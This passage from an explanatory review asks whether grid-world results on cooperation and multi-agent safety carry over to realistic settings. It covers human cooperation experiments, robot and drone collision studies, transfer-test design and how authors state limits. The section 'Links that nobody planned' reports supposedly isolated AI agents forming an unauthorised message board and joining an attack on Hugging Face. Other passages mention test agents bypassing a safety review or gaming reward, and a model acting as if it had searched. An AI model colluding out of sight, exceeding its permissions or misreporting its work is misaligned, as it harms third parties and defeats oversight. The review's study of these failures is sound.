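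In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty cells, so their neighbours changed. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation either. Clusters of cooperators formed, as they do in the simulations, but broke up within a few rounds because the people at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

### Whether the graph or the assumed behaviour was wrong

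The simulated players copied whoever scored highest. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had observed how people choose on a lattice, and Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, built a simulation from those observations. A few people mostly cooperated and others mostly defected. The majority were "moody conditional cooperators", whose next choice depended on their own last choice and on x, the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated:

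- After cooperating, they cooperated again with probability 0.38 + 0.62x.
- After defecting, they switched to cooperation with probability 0.15 − 0.1x.

If all the neighbours cooperated, for example, someone who had also cooperated would do so again with probability 1, but someone who had defected would switch to cooperating with probability 0.05. Neither formula includes the neighbours' scores.

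Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran these rules with 10,000 simulated players on a lattice, on two kinds of irregular network and in a population where anyone could meet anyone. Cooperation settled at the same level in all four. A simple calculation shows why the graph drops out. If everyone follows the moody rule and a share p of the population cooperates, the level is steady when

p = (0.38 + 0.62p)p + (0.15 − 0.1p)(1 − p)

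The two solutions are p ≈ 0.21 and p = 1, but the second is unstable because a few defections start a decline. The calculation replaces each player's x with the population average p and does not include the number of neighbours each player has. The simulations closely matched this approximation on a lattice, although it could have failed there because neighbours affect one another repeatedly. The network did affect how earnings were distributed among the players.

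In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) compared several rules for changing strategy on the same set of networks, including two from real email and secure messaging records. The network strongly affected the final level of cooperation when players copied higher-scoring neighbours, but made no difference when they copied a random neighbour, improved their reply to their neighbours' last moves or learned from their own rewards.

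The model therefore failed mainly in the behaviour it assumed. The experimenters put people on much the same kind of lattice as in the model, but people did not behave as the simulated players had. Results from grid experiments with software agents also depend partly on the agents' learning rule. A lattice result for agents that copy successful neighbours may hold for other agents that do so, whether or not it holds for people. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues make a similar exception for biology, where success affects reproduction directly.

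### Networks that did help people cooperate

*Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) reports an experiment that let people change their links. Nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30 (Harvard, 2011). Cooperation stayed high when people could update their links frequently. They tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

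A cooperator who can drop partners can punish a defector by cutting that one link and keeping the others. On the experimental lattices, by contrast, each person chose one action per round and played it against every neighbour. Someone with one defecting neighbour and three cooperating ones could punish the defector only by defecting against all four. People who moved around Antonioni and colleagues' grid also changed neighbours, but moving away from a defector could mean leaving cooperators behind too.

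In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) found that cooperation did best when links changed at an intermediate rate. They ran 90 networks of about 17 people each, with 1,529 participants in total. When links changed too slowly, people chose to have many ties, even to defectors. A researcher who compared only a fixed network with one whose links changed very often could miss the benefit of letting links change.

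Fixed links can also support cooperation if its benefit is large enough. Suppose a cooperator gives up c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a cooperator inside a cluster earns 2(b − c). A defector at the edge of the cluster has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. The cooperator does better if 2(b − c) > b, or b/c > 2. Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis (2014), in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, tested the general version of this condition with people and found that fixed links supported cooperation when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours.

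*Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* found the same pattern in simulations of 100 learners with two neighbours each. Cooperation was more common on a static network than on a shuffled one when b/c was 6, but not when b/c was 2. Both results agree with earlier experiments on people.

These simulations also limit Cimini and Sánchez's conclusion that networks make no difference to players who ignore their neighbours' scores. One of the two games they report in detail has a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5, so b/c is 3, and their artificial networks gave each player ten neighbours on average. These values are far from meeting the condition for fixed links to help. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* also lists low benefits relative to costs as one possible reason why the human experiments disagreed with the models.

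So the graph does affect whether people cooperate, but under narrower conditions than the original simulations suggested. There is now good evidence that a network can sustain cooperation, but not that placing people on a lattice generally makes them cooperate more.

### More agents make many more pairs

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three carts form three pairs and 20 carts form 190. Suppose each pair meets once and has a 0.1% chance of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is then about 0.3% with three carts and about 17% (1 − 0.999¹⁹⁰) with 20.

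If the failures have a shared cause, such as a fault in software that all the carts run, they may happen together, and the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%. This chance also depends on which carts meet. If walls and one-way lanes mean that each of the 20 carts meets only four others, there are 40 pairs, and the chance falls to about 4% if failures are independent.

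The calculation relies on the assumption that a pair of carts is as safe in a crowd as it is alone, which may be false. A cart that swerves to avoid one neighbour can move into the path of another. An experiment needs at least three carts to show this, and twenty carts can form 1,140 different groups of three.

### Policies trained with three agents and run with twenty

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested this kind of growth directly by training policies with three agents and running them unchanged with up to 20. Each agent is a disc 30 cm across that moves around obstacles in a simulated 10 m square. During training, a safety filter that sees the whole team corrects any unsafe action. After training, the agents act without the filter, and each sees only what lies within its sensing radius. The policy combines information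 about any number of neighbours into a summary of fixed size, so it doesn't need retraining when more agents come into view.

With up to eight agents and two obstacles, no episode contained a collision. When starting points and goals were random, fewer than 1% of episodes had a collision with up to 16 agents, and 3.3% did with 20. In a harder layout, where every agent had to cross to the opposite side of a circle, collisions occurred only with more than 12 agents.

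A policy can pass a test with three agents and fail a larger one even if it handles each pair of agents equally safely in both. A 3.3% failure rate spread over 190 pairs is about 0.018% per pair. At that rate, three agents would have a collision in about 0.05% of episodes. A test of 300 episodes would have only a 15% chance of containing one, so a test without collisions would reveal little. This calculation is rough, because the 3.3% includes collisions with obstacles, and more agents in the same space also crowd each other.

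Small tests can also hide differences between methods. Gadipudi and colleagues varied several parts of the training, including the part that teaches the policy to imitate the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions. They tested each version with three agents and four obstacles, and with 16 agents and two obstacles.

| Version of the training | Episodes with a collision, 3 agents | Episodes with a collision, 16 agents |
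|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Imitation weighted twice as heavily | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Imitation weighted one-fifth as heavily | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Imitation only, with no learning from rewards | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| A different reward-learning algorithm, with imitation | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| No imitation | 8.0% | 100.0% |

With three agents, the first five versions look equally safe. With 16, their collision rates range from 1.3% to 36%. Someone who compared the versions using only three agents would have missed these differences, but would have correctly identified the worst version.

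### Whether seeing less made the agents safer

Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer than full observation. In the hardest training setting, with three agents, four obstacles and limited acceleration, collisions occurred in 8.3% of episodes when agents could observe everything and in none when they saw only their surroundings. But the two groups also used different kinds of neural network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sensing from the effect of the network.

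Another of their experiments uses the local agents' network throughout and changes only the sensing radius during training. With three agents, there were no collisions at any radius tested, including an unlimited one. The 8.3% therefore probably came from the other network or the way it received information, not from seeing too much.

With 16 agents, the collision rate was 13.0% when the sensing radius was unlimited and 7.0% when it was 3 m. But the rate was 15.7% at 2.5 m, 12.0% at 2 m and 13.0% at 1.5 m, so shortening the radius did not steadily improve safety. Each figure comes from only three training runs, and the good result at 3 m may be partly luck. The evidence suggests that these agents lost little by seeing only nearby neighbours, but it does not establish that local sensing is safer.

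The theory behind the safety condition explains why limited sensing can be enough. For agents that can change velocity instantly, the condition lets two agents approach each other faster when they are further apart, and gives each half of the permitted closing speed. At the edge of a 2.5 m sensing radius, each agent's half is 3.0 m/s. An agent can move at no more than 2.83 m/s, so it can't break the condition with anyone it doesn't yet see. Guo and colleagues' controller lacks this protection because it considers only the three nearest neighbours.

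If every agent always keeps to its half, no two agents collide, however many there are. But the learned policy follows this condition only approximately, and its violations can grow with the number of agents. For agents with inertia, which have a similar condition, the typical violation rose from 0.06 m/s² with three agents to 0.50 m/s² with 16.

Gadipudi and colleagues also flew small drones without the filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, which had three drones and a tight row of obstacles, the policy steered two drones together in the central opening and they touched. Only two flights had five drones. They are useful evidence about changing links because the drones began outside each other's sensing range and had to respond to neighbours that appeared during the flight. But a motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the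 flights did not test whether onboard sensors would detect neighbours in time.

### Robots that share information only when close

In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) let the communication graph change as the robots move. Two robots can exchange information only while they are within a set distance of each other. Before a robot acts, a screening step predicts where the action would take it and checks that a safety disc around that position fits inside the space its laser scanner shows to be clear. If the disc doesn't fit, the robot slows down or turns.

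The team succeeds in a simulated run if every robot reaches its goal in time and none collides. Xiao and colleagues ran 100 trials for each team size.

| Robots | Pairs | Success | Collision | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| 7 | 21 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 8 | 28 | 68% | 0% | 32% |

Robots that arrive first stop near the goals and become obstacles for the rest. The screening step keeps later robots out of the crowded area, so they wait or wander until time runs out. As a result, success declines steadily as teams grow, while collisions show no effect of team size. Someone using these results to plan a warehouse needs both measures, because blocked carts may lead staff to weaken the safety checks.

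Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Xiao and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing zero collisions, but their collision check compares the robot's predicted position with the latest scan. Another robot can move into the clear space after that scan, so a guarantee would also need a limit on how far the other robots can move.

Xiao and colleagues ran four wheeled robots in an indoor arena, where they passed through a narrow corridor and reached their goals without a collision. This supports the claim that the method can work on real machines, but it doesn't show how much the changing links between robots mattered. No experiment compared changing links with fixed ones, and four robots in a small arena may have stayed within range of one another for much of the run.

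### Links that nobody planned

In both robot studies, movement determined when a link appeared, but the designers decided what could create one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a different case in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. During a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

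The intended graph had no links between agents, but 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. Every agent that could read the board could see anything posted there, so the agents did not need a separate channel for each pair. A board also stores messages, so two agents can influence each other without being active at the same time, much as agents 1 and 3 did through agent 2 in the averaging example.

One such incident is enough to show that agents don't always stay isolated when their designers intend them to, though it can't tell us how often agents will form such links. It also affects how far results from separately tested agents can support claims about a large group, since those results apply only while the agents remain separate.

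## How to test whether a grid result carries over

Hidden information, continuous motion and changing links can each leave a grid result intact, weaken it or reverse it. Researchers can find out which happens to a particular claim by running a transfer test, an experiment that adds features of the target system and checks whether the result still holds.

### Making a prediction and fixing the agents

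A transfer test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. "Memory helps agents avoid collisions" is too vague, because almost any result could be read as support. "Agents with memory collide less often than reactive agents when each sees only 3 m ahead" is better. Before running the test, the experimenter predicts what will happen in the richer setting. The prediction may give only the sign of an effect if the theory is weak, but can give its size if the theory is stronger.

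In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed real conversations with a new chat model, GPT-5.4, and forecast how often it would misbehave in 20 ways. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the measurements from real use. One of their registered hypotheses was not supported, because on average the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. A result like that is easy to overlook if no prediction is on record.

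The agents must stay the same while the environment changes. Testing a claim about a trained policy requires running the same frozen policy in every condition, while testing a claim about a training method requires retraining in every condition with the same algorithm, network and training budget. The two tests can give different results. For example, a frozen policy trained on the full state may fail when part of that state is hidden, even if retraining with the same method could produce one that works.

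### Eight conditions

Three features that can each be absent or present give 2³ = 8 conditions. The collision rates in this table are invented.

| Partial observability | Continuous dynamics | Changing links | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1% |
| Yes | No | No | 4% |
| No | Yes | No | 3% |
| No | No | Yes | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 15% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4% |
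| Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |

Partial observability alone adds 3 percentage points to the 1% baseline, and continuous dynamics alone adds 2. If these effects simply added together, the rate with both present would be 6%, but it is 15%. The other 9 points come from the combination, so tests of one feature at a time would miss them, just as they would miss the earlier collision that needed both shelving and a delayed decision.

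The last row needs its own runs for the same reason. Changing links add 1 point on their own and nothing extra when paired with either other feature, so the effects in the first seven rows add up to 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 9 = 16% for all three features together. The last row is 8 points higher, and that increase appears only when all three are present.

These predictions add the effects, but one could also multiply them. Partial observability makes collisions four times as common and continuous dynamics makes them three times as common, so multiplying predicts 12% for the two together. The 15% is above both predictions. A result of 9% would have been worse than addition predicts but better than multiplication predicts.

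Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will always depend on the other when measured on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. "The features interact" therefore means little unless the researcher names the scale. The reporting guide *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* says that neither scale points to a particular mechanism. The safest course is to publish all eight rates. The additive scale is usually more useful for collisions because it gives the number of extra accidents.

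Each feature also has to affect the task. The redesign of Overcooked showed that hiding information doesn't guarantee that agents need to remember it. Each feature should also be as strong as it is in the target system, since a delay of 0.05 s may be harmless where one of 0.25 s causes a crash.

### How many runs are enough

With 100 independent episodes per condition, the 9 extra points from combining partial observability and continuous dynamics would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so they would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 300 episodes, the margin would be about 5 points. It would take about 12,400 episodes per condition to show that 15% is above the 12% predicted by multiplication, mostly because a 1% baseline is hard to measure precisely.

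Testing each agent for more episodes doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If collision rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the average over ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* accounts for variation both between design runs and between tests. It runs each design method ten times to get ten controllers for a swarm of 20 robots, then tests each controller ten times in the original simulator and ten times in one with different noise.

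### Which comparison bears on which claim

| Kind of claim | What to examine | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether the failure still appears with the target's features present | Many runs without it, though these cannot rule it out |
| Comparative | The sign of the difference between methods, and their ranking, in each condition | A change of sign or order |
| Rate | The rate in the condition closest to the target | A rate outside the predicted range |
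| Absence | Whether every assumption of the safety argument still holds | One failure |

A claim that one method beats another may not carry over any better than a claim about rates. The order holds if both methods lose the same amount in a harder setting, but Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, found that it often changes. They collected 1,021 control programs that had been tested on swarms of small wheeled robots and reran each one in simulation. Results from the simulator used to design the programs correctly predicted which of two programs did better on real robots only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. For a second simulator with different noise settings, the figure was 54%.

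Most programs had only one run on real robots, so luck decided some of the close contests. That would move any predictor's accuracy towards 50%, but it wouldn't explain accuracy below 50%. The second simulator did better, at 67% against 51%, when the two programs came from different families, such as evolved neural networks and hand-written programs.

Ligot and Birattari tested whether the second simulator was more realistic by designing new programs in it. These programs lost about as much performance on real robots as programs designed in the original simulator, which led the researchers to conclude that design methods overfit whichever simulator they use. A transfer test should therefore use conditions that played no part in training or tuning the agents.

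### A grid puzzle with every difficulty switched on

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) describes a design that covers part of this plan. A language-model agent has to collect three key fragments on a grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 by 5 area around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Moves sometimes fail, hazards spread, and the agent is moved to another cell every 50 steps. Every 100 steps, its actions become less reliable or more costly.

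With all of these difficulties present, each model played 50 episodes on each size of grid. The table gives the percentage that it won.

| Model | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 | 10 by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size. Qwen3's failure is clear, but the evidence for how the other four models rank is weak. On the smallest grid, the leader won only one more episode than each of the next two models. If the episodes are independent, the difference between two models' win rates has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The gaps between the best and worst of the four are 16, 20 and 12 points across the grid sizes.

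They also varied one added difficulty with the others switched off, but ran only five episodes per setting. Three wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Moderate noise appeared to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The paper relates this to earlier evidence that noise can improve adaptation, but with so few episodes, chance is a simpler explanation.

The design tests all the difficulties together and each one alone, but not in pairs, so it can't show which combinations hurt performance. A regression on all the episodes doesn't show this either, because it gives each factor its own weight and has no terms for combinations.

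Two of the features are also hard to assess. The four stronger models' successful episodes lasted between 23 and 85 steps on average, so many ended before the agent's abilities were due to change at step 100. And none of the single-factor experiments varied the size of the agent's view. On the 6 by 6 grid, whose outer ring is wall, an agent near the middle can see all 16 inner cells. On the 10 by 10 grid, it can see at most 25 of the 64 inner cells. A larger grid therefore makes the task longer and also leaves a larger share of the grid out of the agent's view.

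### Five safety grids and their office counterparts

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Víctor Gallego, April 2026) changed the setting instead of adding difficulties. It paired five of the 2017 safety grids with text scenarios about office and software work. In the counterpart of the boat race, for example, an agent handles ten support tickets. Closing a ticket without resolving it earns 3 visible points but loses 1 hidden point, while resolving it earns 1 visible and 1 hidden point.

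The agent plans its actions, reviews the results after each round and rewrites its own instructions. In Gallego's method, the agent is also told which steps were dangerous, but not why. He compared this method with fixed instructions and with reviews based on visible reward alone. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's median hidden score in the last round, first for the grid and then for the text scenario.

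| Grid and text scenario | Fixed instructions | Review of reward only | Review with danger warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects / database migration | 38 / 37 | 35 / 38 | 43 / 46 |
| Off-switch / software deployment | 38 / 47 | 38 / 46 | 42 / 47 |
| Absent supervisor / compliance review | 17 / 15 | 17 / 39 | 25 / 39 |
| Boat race / support tickets | 20 / −10 | −10 / −1 | 20 / 10 |
| Whisky and gold / coding plugin | −4 / −8 | 44 / 43 | 44 / 43 |

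The maximum scores differ between settings, so it is more useful to compare methods within each setting. The comparative result carried over, since the method with danger warnings did at least as well as the others in every setting. With that method, neither Claude nor Gemini 3 Flash took a dangerous step in the last round of the text scenarios.

Gallego's claim that reviewing reward alone makes agents less safe did not carry over. His most striking example is the boat race, where the score fell from 20 to −10. With support tickets, the same kind of review raised Claude's score from −10 to −1 and its compliance score to the maximum. In the deployment scenario, it lowered the score by 1 point, but the agent stopped bypassing the safety review.

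The incentives changed along with the setting, so the realistic setting is probably not the reason for these reversals. In the boat race, going the right way earns 10 visible points and going the wrong way loses 5. In the ticket version, the dishonest strategy earns 30 and the honest one earns 10. The compliance pair changes in the opposite direction. With no supervisor watching, crossing the punished tile on the grid earns 47 points instead of 41, while cutting corners in the unaudited review earns 27 instead of 39. A test meant to change only the setting has to keep the same option more rewarding in both versions.

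Gallego also used only three random seeds, and three safe runs out of three are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Five scenarios are also too few to represent office work. Jia and colleagues built 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, starting from seven hand-written examples of each and using a language model to produce the rest.

### What a multi-agent version needs

Both designs test mainly one agent at a time, so they can't reveal failures that arise between agents. A multi-agent version needs at least three agents, some partners from outside the training group, and runs that differ only in the feature under test.

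*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) shows how to match runs by having teams of language-model agents carry out each task once normally and once with a communication fault. This separates failures caused by the fault from those the team would have had anyway. Comparisons between communication graphs keep the task, model, fault type and fault position the same.

Changing the links between agents without changing what they know is harder. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports tests with 4 to 100 agents in which only the graph of links varied, while the model, prompts and task stayed fixed. Only a graph connecting every pair of agents produced consistent agreement, but each extra link also gave the agents more information. The paper notes that a shared environment can separate links from information, because agents with few links may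 still all see the same state.

For the carts, sensors could determine what each cart sees, and messages could carry only commitments such as "I will wait". An experimenter could then vary sensing and messaging separately. Larger groups contain more pairs of carts, so the results should include collisions per encounter as well as per episode.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Even a good simulation may give the wrong failure rate. Reid and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a safety factor:

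deployment rate = p × n

where p is the failure rate in simulation and n reflects how far the tester trusts the simulation. If p is 2% and n is 5, the estimate is 10%. They recommend a small n for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex setting.

The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because zero times any n is zero. The tester should use an upper bound for p instead. After 300 runs without a failure, that bound is about 1%, or 5% with a safety factor of 5. Williams and colleagues avoid zeros by estimating the rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K failures in N trials. For the same 300 runs, this gives 0.17%, or 0.8% with the same safety factor. This estimate is a reasonable best guess, but a safety case needs the upper bound.

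Multiplying by n also assumes that the missing features make existing failures more common, but they may add new ones instead. In the invented table, going from the baseline to partial observability with continuous dynamics raises the failure rate from 1% to 15%, so n should be 15. If another agent had a baseline of 0.1% and gained the same 14 percentage points, n would have to be 141. Applying one value of n to every method also preserves their simulated order, so the formula can't be used to predict reversals like those that occurred with robot swarms.

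The main weakness is that testers have to choose the safety factor, n, by judgement. Reid and colleagues give no procedure for calculating it, and two careful testers could choose 3 and 30. Williams and colleagues' forecasts offer some evidence about how large it might need to be. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but one was much further off. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and that it would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. The real figure was 35.2, so a safety factor of 5 would have been too small, since it would have raised the forecast only to 8.5.

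Those forecasts started from real conversations with an earlier version of the same product. A grid has much less in common with a warehouse, so there is little reason to think a factor of 5 would be enough in that case.

### From simulation to monitored use

A more reliable way to choose n is to measure how the failure rate changes as tests become more realistic. Reid and colleagues propose four stages, and ask testers to investigate any disagreement between stages before moving on:

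1. Simple simulations, which show how agents behave and interact.
2. Tests in an isolated copy of the system, with realistic constraints.
3. A small pilot in real use, with extra controls and supervision.
4. Full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and ways to discover unexpected ones.

For the carts, the eight conditions belong to stage 1. Stage 2 could run the carts' actual software against recorded traffic, and stage 3 could use two aisles at reduced speed. If collisions occur in 2% of runs in stage 1 and 6% in stage 2, the measured factor for that step is 3. The factor for the next step can't be inferred from this one, but a large jump is a reason to stop and find the cause. During the pilot, staff should record every intervention, because some will have prevented a collision.

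Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a test of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend causing trouble deliberately, for instance by cutting a communication channel or adding a faulty agent. This can show that a serious failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, since the tester chose how often to cause the trouble.

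Monitoring also has to continue after good early results. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

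## How authors state these limits, and how to state them precisely

A transfer test starts from a guess about which feature missing from the grid matters most. The researchers who built the grid can usually make that guess best, because they know what they left out and why. They can help readers by naming the missing feature, the claim that depends on it, the likely direction of the error, and a test that would show whether the claim holds. Their abstract should then stay within those limits.

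### Three statements compared

Three papers from 2025 show how differently authors handle these limits. The first studies messages between two agents, the second a safety shield for a single agent, and the third collision avoidance among drones and air taxis. The first two use grids. The three papers are contrasting examples, not a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of statement is.

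Hill and colleagues, who compared one-bit messages with messages about plans, write that their grid's "simplicity is a feature" because a deterministic grid separates the effect of communication from complications such as physics and chance. That is a good reason to start with a grid, but it doesn't show whether the effect would survive if those complications were added back.

The paper ends by listing the missing features as future work: world models that represent uncertainty, realistic physics and larger teams. Hill and colleagues call the grid results a proof of concept and propose robot simulators and real robots as the next step. They don't say whether they expect the advantage of plan messages to shrink, disappear or stay the same in those settings.

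They had enough information to predict how failed moves would affect their result. The plans in the messages cover three moves, and on their grid a chosen move always succeeds. If each move failed 20% of the time, all three moves would succeed in only about 51% of plans (0.8³), which would probably reduce the advantage of sending plans. Plan messages might still outperform the other method, because they led by 69 percentage points on the 10 by 10 grid.

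Hill and colleagues report a more informative limit in their appendix. When they made the network for the one-bit method larger or smaller, it generally took longer to train or failed to learn. The method's low scores may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to tune, in which case the comparison overstates the general advantage of plan messages. Yet in the introduction they suggest that explicit world models are "essential" for complex coordination between embodied agents. This is in effect an absence claim, that no method without such a model would be good enough, and comparing two methods on a grid can't establish it.

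Jin and colleagues attach a limit to a specific claim. Their shield simulates a few steps ahead to choose good replacements for unsafe actions. They conclude that it finds optimal actions "given that the full environment can be observed and only static obstacles are present". The optimality claim therefore doesn't cover a robot that has a partial view or has to deal with moving obstacles. The safety guarantee separately requires that the agent start in a safe state and that the shield's model include every transition that can occur.

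Jin and colleagues also report a test in which their shield lost to a simpler one that just stops the agent. A gate on the shortest path stays closed until the third time step. The simpler shield waits at the gate and then takes the optimal path, while theirs needed 5–6% more steps than the optimum when it looked one or two steps ahead. They point out that this result depends on when the gate opens. If it stayed closed until step 7 or later, going round would be better, and the simpler shield would leave the agent waiting. Stating when the ranking should change makes a limit like this easy for another researcher to check.

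Jin and colleagues are less careful in the abstract, where they describe their approach as "robust to distribution shifts, e.g., between simulation and reality". Their tests used small grids in which new obstacles appeared or a gate closed after training. The shield checked each action against the current obstacles, so these changes made the learned policy out of date but not the safety check. Moving from a simulation to a real robot could affect the check too, for instance if a sensor placed an obstacle in the wrong cell. "Robust to two changes of layout on small grids" would describe the evidence accurately.

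*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific limit on a guarantee. For two vehicles, its method calculates in advance which combinations of positions and speeds still allow them to avoid a collision, and a safety filter corrects their actions while there is still time. This can fail with three vehicles, because avoiding one may mean steering towards another. In a simulation with three aircraft, every pair starts in a state from which those two could stay apart, and all three manoeuvre to stay apart, but they still come closer than the safety distance.

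Choi and colleagues reduce this problem by training a policy that helps agents avoid having several others nearby at once. If an agent still has several neighbours, the filter deals with the most urgent one. Choi and colleagues write that "Our safety guarantees are currently limited to pairwise interactions", because an agent's neighbours may get in each other's way even if the agent has no conflict of its own, and checking every combination remains an open problem. This tells the reader which claim is limited, what breaks it and in which direction, since a group may be in danger even when every pair looks safe.

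Choi and colleagues describe the limits of their hardware tests less completely. Three small drones flew through shared waypoints, and a motion-capture system in the room emulated the local observations of onboard sensors. The paper acknowledges that this "may not fully reflect real-world operational constraints", but does not say which way it might bias the results. Onboard sensors add noise, delay and missed detections, so the method would probably be less safe with them than it was in these flights.

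Elsewhere in the paper, they claim more than their own stated limits allow. Their method had no near-collisions in 25 simulated episodes with eight drones, and they call it "the only method that guarantees 100% safety" when the number of agents increases. By the earlier calculation for runs without a failure, this result is compatible with near-collisions in up to 11% of episodes. In their limitations section, they also rule out a formal guarantee for more than two agents.

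According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces conflict "while maintaining safety", which is too strong a description of the results from its two air-taxi simulations. Aircraft came closer than the safety distance in 0.021% and 0.056% of the recorded data. A policy trained without the safety filter had rates of 0.055% and 0.058%, so there was almost no improvement in the second scenario. These were breaches of a 1,500-foot separation, not crashes, and the scenarios represented emergencies in which central traffic control had failed.

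| What a reader needs | Hill and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing feature | Yes: physics, chance and larger teams | Yes: moving obstacles and continuous space | Yes: guarantees for groups, onboard sensing and a third dimension |
| The claim it affects | No | Yes, for optimality | Yes, for the guarantee |
| The direction of error | No | Only for the gate's opening time | Yes for the guarantee, no for sensing |
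| A test | In outline, with no prediction | No, only extensions of the method | In outline, with no prediction |
| An abstract within the limits | No | No | Partly |

All three papers name missing features, and two connect a feature to a particular claim, but none describes a test with a predicted result. Guo and colleagues, whose controller keeps agents apart in continuous time, came closer to describing one when they reported that their integration error shrinks as the time step gets shorter. That gives the direction of the error and suggests how to check it.

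### What authors are asked to report

Psychologists have faced a similar problem, because they often study a small group of people and draw conclusions about a much larger one. Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017), in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, argue that few papers identify the population their results should apply to, which leaves readers to assume the broadest one possible. They propose that every empirical paper include a statement that identifies and justifies this population. In a grid study, the population would correspond to the environments, agents and partners for which the authors expect the result to hold.

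Under the strict rule in the definition *Constraints on Generality (COG)* from FORRT, a project that promotes training in open and reproducible research, readers should also assume that any condition missing from the statement has no theoretical relevance to whether the effect can be replicated. Suppose the statement for the two-cart experiment listed the lane layout and the number of carts, but not that carts stop instantly. It would then imply that the result also holds for carts that need time to brake, and a single test could prove that claim wrong.

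The rule is hard to follow, because nobody can list every condition, and authors may leave one out because they never thought of it. But it gives them a reason to look for the conditions that matter. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), in its *guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, also recommends giving any reasons to expect findings to vary with the sample, and how they would vary. For a grid-world experiment, that would mean explaining how the result should change with, for example, more agents or a longer delay.

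In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) worked with 30 researchers to develop a worksheet for describing the limitations of machine-learning research. For each limitation, authors record its type, its source, the alternatives they had and what readers need to know about its effect on the results. The type most relevant to grid worlds is "fidelity", or how well the formal problem matches the real one that motivated it.

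One of the worksheet's examples shows which assumption may fail, which claim would fail with it and how performance would change. An imaginary team has a method that combines advice from several forecasters, and its theory assumes that every forecaster makes every prediction. The team notes that real forecasters are sometimes unavailable, that its guarantee would not hold in that case, and that it expects an increase in "regret", which is how much worse the method does than a benchmark such as the best single forecaster.

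Smith and colleagues also describe Lingard and Watling's three ways of writing about limitations. Authors may confess their flaws and ask for forgiveness, mention limitations only to dismiss them, or reflect on how their assumptions affect the results. Calling simplicity a feature can easily become a dismissal if authors don't explain what the simplicity might hide.

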